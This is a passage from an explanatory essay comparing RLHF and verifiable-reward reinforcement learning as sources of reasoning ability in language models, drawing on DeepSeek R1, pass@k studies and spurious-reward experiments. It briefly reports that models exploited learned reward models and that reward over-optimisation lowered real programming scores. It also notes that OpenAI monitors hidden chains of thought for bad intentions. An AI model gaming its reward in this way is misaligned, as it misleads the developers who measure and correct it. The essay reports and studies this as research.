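| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 71.6 | 75.1 | 81.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.2 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 30.2 | 33.3 | 38.5 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 66.3 | 45.5 | 83.7 |

RLHF produced nearly three-quarters of the total improvement in contest programming and over a third of the improvement in competition mathematics. The 14-billion-parameter model's programming score rose by 9.2 points at the same stage, though its AIME 2025 score rose by only 0.7. These scores are averages over repeated attempts, so they are much less noisy than GPT-4's single run of each exam. They are hard to reconcile with any general claim that RLHF does not affect reasoning performance.

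The team had removed mathematics and contest programming prompts from the RLHF stage, so the improvement didn't come from human judgements of those problems. In early experiments, leaving the mathematics prompts in had lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%. The team thought the reward model was less reliable on such problems than an automatic check.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to shorter and less repetitive answers. The models had a limit of 64,000 tokens on the tests, and a model that is still repeating itself when it reaches the limit gets no credit. If that happened on 15% of problems, and the model would have solved two-thirds of those had it finished, finishing in time would raise its score by 10 points even if it had learned no new techniques. The team tracked token use in one version of the 8-billion-parameter model. In that version, RLHF sharply reduced the amount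 of reasoning while accuracy rose on easy, medium and hard programming problems. Later training on mathematics and code made the reasoning longer again and raised accuracy further.

Human preferences may not fully explain the shorter reasoning. The reward model scored only the final response, not the reasoning before it. But each answer was limited to 12,000 tokens during training, and if the model hadn't finished reasoning by then, the reward model scored the unfinished text, usually very low. Training therefore strongly favored finishing within the limit, regardless of what people liked about the answers. A simple reward for finishing in time might have produced some of the same gain.

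The preferences were also only partly human. The reward model was trained on 82,000 pairs of answers, and about 46,000 of them came from two public datasets with human ratings. NVIDIA generated others by having one language model write a good answer and a stronger one write an answer to a slightly different question. The reward model also started as a 72-billion-parameter language model that already contained considerable knowledge. In a separate experiment with an older 7-billion-parameter solver, using this reward model instead of one a tenth of its size raised the AIME 2025 score by about 3% but hardly changed programming scores.

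The drop on IFEval shows a drawback of rewarding general quality. IFEval checks whether answers meet exact requirements, such as a word limit, and a reward model may score a fuller answer higher even if it breaks one. A later stage with automatic checks raised the IFEval score above its level before the drop.

The results are evidence that B, the claim that another kind of reinforcement learning produced the capability, doesn't explain every improvement in reasoning scores after SFT. They are much weaker evidence that RLHF created capability, because the scores are single-attempt averages. Testing the SFT model with many samples per problem and a larger token limit would show how many of the newly solved problems it could already solve. A full training run without RLHF would show whether the later stages could have reached the same final scores.

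## Reasoning models trained on checkable answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1. It trained R1-Zero by applying RLVR directly to a base model, without SFT or preference rewards, and accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It trained R1 in several stages, including some with preference rewards, and published test scores after each. These results are the most direct published test of claim A, that RLHF did not produce the capability in question, and claim B, that another kind of reinforcement learning did.

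### One training step

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained both models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several solutions to the same problem. Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The model writes four solutions, with final answers of 47, 53, 53 and 41. A program compares each with the stored answer, 47, and gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0.

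GRPO then calculates an advantage for each solution, which measures how well it did relative to the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward for solution i, G is the number of solutions and std is the standard deviation. In the example, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct solution has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

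Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to increase

(1/G) Σ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β × KL

where ρᵢ is the solution's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The way to increase this quantity is to make the solution ending in 47 more probable and the other three less probable. The clip function keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so that the model gains nothing from moving a solution's probability further than that in one update. DeepSeek set ε to 10 for R1, so a correct solution's term stops growing once the solution is 11 times as probable as before. The KL term is the same kind of penalty that RLHF uses.

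Rare successes have the largest effect. In a group of 16, the size DeepSeek used, a single correct solution has an advantage of 3.87. If 15 are correct, each has an advantage of only 0.26. The model learns nothing from groups in which all the solutions are right or all are wrong. Several teams therefore test problems in advance and keep those the model solves roughly 20% to 80% of the time, according to Lambert's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*.

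Each solution gets a single advantage value, so the update moves the probabilities of all its tokens in the same direction. If a correct solution includes a false start, the update makes the false start more probable too.

### What changes from RLHF

For problems with a checkable answer, RLVR needs no human comparisons and no reward model. The rest of the procedure is much the same.

Separately, GRPO also removes the value model. In PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, this second network predicts the final reward from a partly written answer, and the update depends on the difference between the actual and predicted reward. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained. Predicting the reward is especially hard with a long chain of thought, because the model may later revise what it has written. GRPO replaces the prediction with the group's average reward.

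RLVR can succeed without this change. Guo and colleagues found that PPO nearly matched GRPO on mathematics problems after they tuned one of PPO's settings. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a public project that followed R1-Zero within weeks, used ordinary PPO with simple rule-based rewards.

People still decide what counts as a right answer. Lambert, whose team coined the term RLVR, recalls that they first planned to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. "Verifiable" fits better because many programs can be correct, and tests can accept all of them. DeepSeek's training problems included about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. For thousands of programming problems whose official tests weren't public, it had a language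 model write programs to generate tests, then kept the tests that accepted correct submissions and rejected faulty ones.

The KL penalty remained in R1-Zero's training, but it did little to hold the model near its starting point. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. With that β and a reward of 1, the reweighting formula would multiply a correct answer's relative probability by exp(1000). PPO normally subtracts its penalty from the reward at each token, which can discourage long answers. GRPO avoids this by applying the penalty separately from the reward. According to Lambert, many teams have dropped the penalty for mathematics because a reliable check is hard to exploit, though some now use it again to stabilise training on long tasks with tools.

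### R1-Zero

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between two tags and then give an answer. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for this training because they had seen models exploit them in long runs.

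The model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions per step, and training ran for 10,400 steps, which makes about 5.3 million solutions in total. DeepSeek estimates that this training cost $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU hour and not counting the cost of the base model.

On the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high school students, average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest of five levels in the MATH collection, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

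Memorised answers probably don't explain these scores. The 2024 AIME took place before the base model's data cutoff in July 2024, and DeepSeek removed texts that overlapped with test questions but could have missed paraphrases. But R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a 2024 Chinese mathematics olympiad held after the cutoff, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3, a chat model that DeepSeek made from the same base model with SFT and reinforcement learning.

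This is strong evidence for A. R1-Zero was trained without RLHF and does very well at competition mathematics, whereas testing A usually means guessing how a model would have performed without RLHF. However, its pretraining data included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, which later became an issue in a dispute over distillation. Some effects of other companies' RLHF could have reached it through those pages.

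The rise from 15.6% is also good evidence for B, since RLVR was the only training between the two measurements. However, the starting score may be too low, because a better prompt could have helped the base model. The rise also doesn't show whether RLVR created the ability or made the model use it reliably. That depends on which problems the base model can solve when given many attempts.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for Nature, points out in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that RLVR alone wouldn't have been enough with a much weaker base model. A group of 16 attempts includes at least one correct solution 93% of the time if the base model solves the problem in 15.6% of attempts, but less than 2% of the time if it solves the problem in 0.1% of attempts.

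DeepSeek gives pretraining much of the credit too. In the supplement to the Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the team explains that the base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could produce plausible solutions from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

### Longer solutions and mixed languages

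R1-Zero's solutions grew steadily from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although the reward had no term for length. Longer solutions became more common because they were more often correct, for instance when the model checked a step or tried a second method.

Guo and colleagues attribute this growth entirely to the model's own adaptation, but at step 8,200 they also doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. They report that both length and accuracy jumped as a result, so the earlier limit had apparently been restricting the model.

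The same change complicates the paper's best-known observation. During training, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. In one solution, the model interrupted its algebra, wrote that it was having an "aha moment", and began to re-examine its work. The team takes the surge as a sign that the model learned new kinds of reflection at particular points in training, but the surge came at about the time the limit doubled, and longer solutions have more room for such words.

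Kambhampati doubts that this text reveals how the model reaches its answers. A reward that depends only on the final answer strengthens useful and pointless steps alike, so it gives little reason to think the written steps correspond to the model's internal process. His objection doesn't affect the accuracy figures.

A model can reach correct answers through reasoning that is hard to read. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, probably because the base model's training data were mostly in those two languages. It also followed exact instructions poorly and did badly on tests of general conversation. One would expect these weaknesses if RLHF and SFT shape a model's conduct and RLVR improves its reasoning.

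### R1, stage by stage

DeepSeek made R1 to fix these problems. It saved three intermediate versions, called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

1. Dev1 is the base model after SFT on a few thousand long solutions. R1-Zero had written the originals. Human annotators reworked some of them into a more natural style, and a language model then rewrote others in the same way.
2. Dev2 is Dev1 after RLVR, with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language.
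3. Dev3 is the base model after SFT on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning solutions, mostly sampled from Dev2 and filtered for correctness. The rest covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks.
4. R1 is Dev3 after 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. Checkable problems continued to earn rule-based rewards, and the last 400 steps added general requests with preference rewards.

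| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
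| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preference) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (preference) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The RLVR stage, from Dev1 to Dev2, raised the two mathematics scores by 15 and 16 points and LiveCodeBench by 6. It raised AlpacaEval by about 6 points and lowered ArenaHard by about 4. The final stage, which included the preference rewards, raised AlpacaEval by more than 25 points and ArenaHard by almost 17, but neither mathematics score gained as much as 2.

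In mathematics, this pattern fits the claim that preferences shape conduct and checkable rewards improve reasoning. The evidence from programming is less clear. The Codeforces rating rose by 283 points in the final stage, almost twice its gain in the RLVR stage. Guo and colleagues call the final gains in mathematics and code marginal, which is hard to reconcile with this figure, because in an Elo-type system a player rated 283 points higher should win about 84% of the time.

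The preference rewards probably didn't cause that gain. The final stage also rewarded correct programs, and its first 1,300 steps had no preference rewards. DeepSeek also found that with longer training against the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while Codeforces performance fell. This is the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues had measured in smaller models, and it is why DeepSeek kept the preference stage short. Scores from step 1,300 would show how much of the gain came before the preference rewards, but the published table has no scores between Dev3 and the finished model.

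*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, suggests that the preference rewards come last because reasoning skills are fragile at first and need reliable rewards until they are well established.

### The indirect role of SFT

SFT also had a large effect on R1's mathematics. The base model scored 15.6% on AIME, and Dev1 scored 59.0% after SFT on only a few thousand examples. The gain was 43 points, compared with 15 from the RLVR stage that followed. Dev3 scored 78.1%, although DeepSeek's training details describe it as the base model with SFT alone.

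Those figures alone could understate the importance of reinforcement learning. The examples for Dev1 came from R1-Zero, and most of the reasoning examples for Dev3 came from Dev2. Both R1-Zero and Dev2 had learned through RLVR, so SFT passed on solutions that reinforcement learning had made common. Counting only the last method used on a model would therefore credit SFT alone with Dev3's reasoning.

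The shortcut also had drawbacks. R1-Zero scored 9 points higher than the finished R1 on the Chinese olympiad and 4 points higher on the science test GPQA Diamond. Guo and colleagues suspect that human-written solutions can limit what a model discovers, because people often leave out the checking and backtracking. R1-Zero may also have done better simply because it had a long RLVR run with a higher length limit.

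### Whose preferences R1 learned

R1's training on preference rewards was reinforcement learning from AI feedback, not RLHF in the narrow sense. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers and used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to judge which answer in each pair was better. DeepSeek-V3 judged every pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled. The team kept only pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of the better and worse answers.

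R1's final stage is therefore only indirect evidence about human preferences. It shows what happened when a developer rewarded general helpfulness with a learned reward model, and one trained on human choices might have had a different effect. This limitation doesn't apply to R1-Zero, which had no preference training of either kind.

The gains on the preference benchmarks should also be treated with some caution. Language models judge the answers on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, and DeepSeek-V3 used ArenaHard's prompt format when it made the judgements for R1's training. Because R1's training resembled the ArenaHard test, part of its 17-point gain there may not carry over to other measures. But users also liked the finished model. A few days after its release, it shared first place on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting.

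### OpenAI's account of its own models

OpenAI had released o1-preview in September 2024, four months before R1. It has not published a counterpart to DeepSeek's table for o1, so outsiders have to rely mainly on what OpenAI's staff have said about the model's training.

The fullest recent account is by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) dates the breakthrough to mid-2023 and a research project called RLSlow. Its first results convinced him that OpenAI could train reasoning models on a much larger scale, "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". He was describing post-training as elicitation, as OpenAI had in 2022 when it suggested that InstructGPT's training "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do.

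Pachocki calls RLHF "key to training early AI assistants" and lists it among advances in alignment, but he credits progress on reasoning to a different line of work. His essay supports A and B as a description of how OpenAI's researchers understand their own models, and he had direct knowledge of the project. But it is a senior employee's testimony, written three years later, and it includes no scores from RLSlow, no description of the rewards and no comparison with a model trained some other way. DeepSeek's results make his account more plausible by showing that such training can work, but they can't confirm what OpenAI did.

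He does give one specific detail about the rewards, which is that OpenAI has tried since o1-preview to reward only the outcome of the reasoning. The company hid o1-preview's chain of thought from users mainly to protect it from pressure to look acceptable. It hopes that a model under no such pressure will reveal bad intentions in its reasoning, where monitors can find them. DeepSeek did this only in part. Its helpfulness reward covered just the final response, but its safety reward also covered the reasoning, and its language reward applied to the reasoning directly.

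### Current models mix the rewards

R1's separate training stages make it unusually easy to compare the two kinds of reward. Lambert teaches RLHF and RLVR as distinct methods but calls the clean distinction "pedagogical, but in practice rare". Developers now combine automatic checks with preference models and written criteria.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, released in December 2025, went through SFT, RLVR on many kinds of task, and RLHF. Pachocki says OpenAI's current models are rewarded both for reaching a goal and for behaving in line with a preference model or a written specification, with an AI usually doing the evaluation. He calls this a core part of how companies make modern assistants. Other 2026 releases are harder to classify. Lambert summarises the training of Arcee's Trinity-Large-Thinking, released in April, as SFT and reinforcement learning, but does not specify where the rewards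 came from.

Distillation makes the division even less clear. For MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi trained a separate specialist model for each area, such as mathematics, code and search, and then trained a single student model to match them all. The student's skill in mathematics would depend on the rewards used to train its mathematics teacher, even if the student never received those rewards.

When a developer rewards both checked answers and preferred responses in the same run, no version of the model exists from just before or just after the preference training. A gain in reasoning could come from the checked answers, or from the preference training reducing repetition and helping the model finish in time, as happened with NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade.

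## Whether base models can already solve what trained models solve

If R1-Zero's base model could already solve the mathematics problems that R1-Zero solves, given enough attempts, then R1-Zero's large gain from RLVR would support the claim that post-training only draws out abilities learned in pretraining. Researchers have tested many smaller models for this hidden ability.

This dispute concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), not RLHF. The models in these experiments were trained with rewards based on checkable answers or with deliberately meaningless rewards, and no human preferences were involved. R1-Zero learned to reason without RLHF whichever side is right, so the outcome doesn't affect A.

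### The pass@k test

A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts will usually fail if it gets only one. With 64 attempts, it has about a 96% chance of solving the problem at least once, because the chance of failing every time is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. Comparing the base and trained models' pass@k therefore helps to distinguish what a model can do from what it usually does.

To reduce noise, researchers usually draw n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones and calculate the chance that a random group of k contains at least one of them:

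pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@64 is 96%. If training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@64 falls to 50%.

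### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in many models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with versions that other teams had trained with RLVR. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem on six test sets, which ranged from school arithmetic to the 2024 AIME.

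The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. One trained model started almost 30 points ahead of its base model on AIME and still lost its lead. The same pattern appeared in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures.

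The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models could not. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a published sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved. The team gave the base models no worked examples in the prompt. Such examples often help, so the test may have underestimated the base models.

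Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

| Model | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
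| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

As training continued, single-attempt accuracy rose, but the model could solve fewer Omni-MATH problems when given many attempts. Less varied output explains only part of this decline. When the team raised the randomness of a trained model's sampling to match the base model's, the trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model when k, the number of attempts per problem, was large.

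In some of these results, though, the base model did not overtake the trained ones. The team tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and on MATH500 all six produced a model with a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model. On the Omni-MATH test, three of the six matched or slightly beat the base model. The evidence that RLVR didn't expand what these models could solve is therefore stronger than the evidence that RLVR reduced what they could solve.

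Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current RLVR can achieve, which supports a narrower claim than C. In the same study, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. Distillation is a form of post-training, so by the team's own measure, post-training can create capabilities.

### Objections to the comparison

With enough attempts, a model may reach a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. The team therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, after the team removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning, the base model had valid solutions to 5 of 6 and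 the trained model to 4 of 6. Guessing also rarely produces a program that passes every test, and the base models caught up with the trained models on programming problems too.

Deciding what counts as valid still takes judgement. One base-model solution that the paper prints as correct contains two mistakes that cancel out. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model's final equation is right, but it totals the ownership figures as 1,924 instead of 2,024 and then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The result is still 1,119, which gives the correct answer of 73. The method is sound, so the answer isn't a lucky guess, but a strict marker would not accept the solution.

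The training was also short and narrow. At 1,024 solutions per step, 450 steps produced about 460,000 solutions, compared with about 5.3 million for R1-Zero. Most of the mathematics models from other teams had trained only on GSM8K and MATH, whose problems the base models could often solve already. The base model solved 96.2% of MATH500 within 256 attempts, which left only 19 problems on which a trained model could show a new ability.

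In the programming experiments, the starting models had already been through post-training, and one had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. If such a model can already solve a problem, the ability may have come from that earlier training rather than from pretraining. All these models are also small compared with commercial systems, whose developers can train for longer on more varied tasks. The study is good evidence about the RLVR recipes that academic teams used in early 2025, but it can't establish a limit on RLVR in general.

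### Rewards that contain no information

If RLVR mainly draws out existing abilities, even a poor reward might sometimes be enough to improve a model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
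|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing; a coin toss decides | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards can't teach a model mathematics, so a model that improves when trained on them must already have had some ability that its score before training didn't show. But these rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

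The team traced part of the difference to a habit of Qwen2.5-Math, which often reasons by writing Python code even though it can't run it. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even with meaningless rewards. More frequent use of code can't explain the whole gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised the score only to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points, but random rewards raised it by 21.4 points.

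Rewards assigned by coin toss favour no particular answer, so the push towards code has to come from the algorithm. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes it to the clip function in GRPO, which limits how far one update can move a probability. If the limits are 20% either way, a token with a probability of 90% can't reach the upper limit, because 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%. A token at 1% gets no upward push beyond 1.2%. Both can reach their lower limits, so random pushes tend to make common tokens more common.

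The base model's starting score of 49.4% is disputed. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, compared their trained models with base models that had scored badly because of poor prompts. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a blog post about the paper, gives a disputed alternative of 64.3%. Measured from that score, random rewards would have added only 6.5 points and correct rewards 14.2, while the box reward would have made the model slightly worse.

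Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, which is that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer 53.6% of the time. Llama 3.1 scored 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test published after Qwen's release, Qwen completed none of the problems exactly.

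The team then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and repeated the training. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers soon damaged it. This shows that accurate rewards matter when the model can't rely on memory. The trained model also exceeded what the team considered the base model's ceiling, but elsewhere in the paper they estimate that ceiling with pass@16, which is much easier to exceed than a ceiling based on 256 attempts.

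Memorisation could also explain some of Qwen2.5-7B's success over many attempts in the pass@k results. The model, which Yue and colleagues studied most closely, completed 21.2% of the truncated MATH-500 problems word for word. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, which also appeared in Llama and on newer programming problems.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops the idea that meaningless rewards switch Qwen from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the role of contamination and points out that its training problems don't appear among Qwen's listed sources. However, Wu and colleagues' explanation concerns the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

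*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports a later experiment that weakens the idea that only Qwen responds to random rewards. A partly pretrained OLMo-2 model was trained with random rewards on "questions" made of random tokens, along with an instruction to solve the mathematics problem and show its reasoning. Its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on the random tokens alone gave a very different result. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics to learn, so this is strong evidence that a large gain can be pure elicitation. It doesn't show that the gains from correct rewards are also elicitation. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards did clearly better on AIME 2025, which Qwen couldn't have memorised, than the other rewards, which changed the score by between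 −0.4 and 4.5 points.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Base models already reflect sometimes, although DeepSeek took R1-Zero's growing use of words such as "wait" as a sign that it was learning to reflect. In the solution about the town's residents, Qwen got a negative number of people on its first attempt, wrote that there must be an error, and started again.

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi and colleagues studied four reasoning habits: checking a result, abandoning a failing approach, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the desired result. They found that a model's tendency to use these habits before reinforcement learning strongly affected how much it improved. A small amount of fine-tuning on examples of the habits also helped models that lacked them to improve.

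The team added the habits and saw the effect, so the second finding supports a causal role for them. The finding is mixed evidence for C because RLVR built on existing habits, but some models got those habits from fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

### Better answers without training

In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du tried to get the benefits of RLVR by changing only how they sampled from a base model. They report that their method, power sampling, matched and sometimes beat a leading reinforcement learning algorithm on single attempts, without training or a checker.

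The method raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescales the results:

q(y) = p(y)^α / Z

With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The reweighting formula for reinforcement learning gives the same distribution if the reward is log p(y) and β is 1/3, since p × exp(3 log p) = p⁴. In effect, the method rewards answers that the model already gives high probability, so it can work only if those answers tend to be correct.

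Power sampling makes likely complete answers more likely, while ordinary low-temperature sampling makes likely tokens more likely one step at a time. Suppose a solution can start in two ways. The first has a probability of 60% but splits into ten continuations at 6% each. The second has a probability of 40% and leads to a single continuation. Low-temperature sampling at the matching temperature chooses the first start about 84% of the time. Power sampling with α = 4 chooses the second more than 99% of the time, because the second start's one complete answer is much more likely than any of the first start's ten.

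There are too many possible answers to add up all their probabilities, so the method generates an answer, repeatedly regenerates parts of it, and uses the model's probabilities to accept or reject each change. This is slow, but *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy.

However, power sampling did not help much in a later test on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied it to a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters. On 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, it scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling and slightly below the 11.1% from always choosing the most likely token. On the 2025 problems, it scored 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling and 13.3% for always choosing the most likely token. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. So far, results with power sampling show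 that some base models can do better than their usual scores suggest, but not that sampling can generally replace RLVR.

### Longer training

ProRL (2025), NVIDIA's recipe for long training runs, is the best-known evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. ProRL reports that trained models consistently beat their starting models, including on some tasks where the starting model failed no matter how many times it was sampled. NVIDIA's researchers interpret this as the discovery of new ways to solve problems.

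ProRL's graphs stop at 256 attempts, though. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts would fail 256 times in a row about 97% of the time. ProRL shows that longer training can bring problems within practical reach, which meets Li and Liu's definition of capability creation, but it doesn't show that the starting model could never have written those solutions. When other researchers sampled one ProRL model thousands of times, it failed on more questions that the starting model could solve than it solved new ones.

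### Reliable steps add up

A model can gain the ability to solve long problems by getting better at short ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use a problem with five steps as an example. If the model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem with probability

0.3⁵ = 0.0024, or about once in 400 attempts.

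If training raises each step to 70%, the probability becomes

0.7⁵ = 0.168, or about once in 6 attempts.

Each step has become a little over twice as likely to be correct, but the full solution is 69 times as likely. This could look like a new capability on a pass@k test, even though the model learned no new kind of step.

To test this, the team trained models on four invented systems of algebra. In one, each element is a sequence of three letters. To combine two elements, you number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and add them position by position, starting again at A after Z. For example, A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The training problems all had a single operation, while the test problems had two to five.

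Before training, the models failed some of these longer problems in all 128 attempts. After 100 steps of RLVR, they solved 22.6% of those problems at least once in eight attempts, with an average success rate of about 60% on the ones they solved. The product of the success rates on individual steps also predicted success on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain these results, because the systems were invented and training included no multi-step problems.

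Wang and colleagues conclude that RLVR creates new capabilities, but their measure depends heavily on the sampling budget. They treat the five-step example as impossible for the base model, but a model that succeeds on average once in 400 attempts has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. Most of their starting models had also been through instruction tuning, so the experiment is stronger evidence about what RLVR adds than about what pretraining alone can do. The gains were uneven, as Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single steps they had previously done well.

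Defenders of C can reply, as with the arithmetic experiment, that the model only got better at using steps it already knew. This is somewhat convincing for five steps but less so for twenty, because a model with a 10% chance of getting each step right would need 10²⁰ attempts on average, while a model with a 95% chance would need about three. The first model can do every step, but it is useless to someone who needs the whole solution.

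### At the edge of competence

Many of these results can be reconciled if the effect of RLVR depends on how hard the training problems are for the base model. If the model already solves them fairly often, training mainly makes it more reliable. If it solves them only rarely, or can do the parts but not the whole, training may extend what it can solve. If it never solves them and has no easier problems to learn from, the reward has nothing to reinforce. This view fits Zhang, Neubig and Yue's arithmetic experiment, in which pass@128 rose only when the training problems were slightly too long for the model.

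Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) based a training method on this idea in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sampled each problem up to 256 times to find the problems that the model solved only after many attempts or not at all. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability, trained the model on solutions written with a teacher model's help, and then used RLVR on problems of suitable difficulty.

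Across five starting models and three mathematics tests, ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the new method raised it by 9.8 points. The small drop supports Yue and colleagues' finding with a wider set of models, and the gain shows that the limit can be raised. But the teacher's solutions added outside information, so the gain can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

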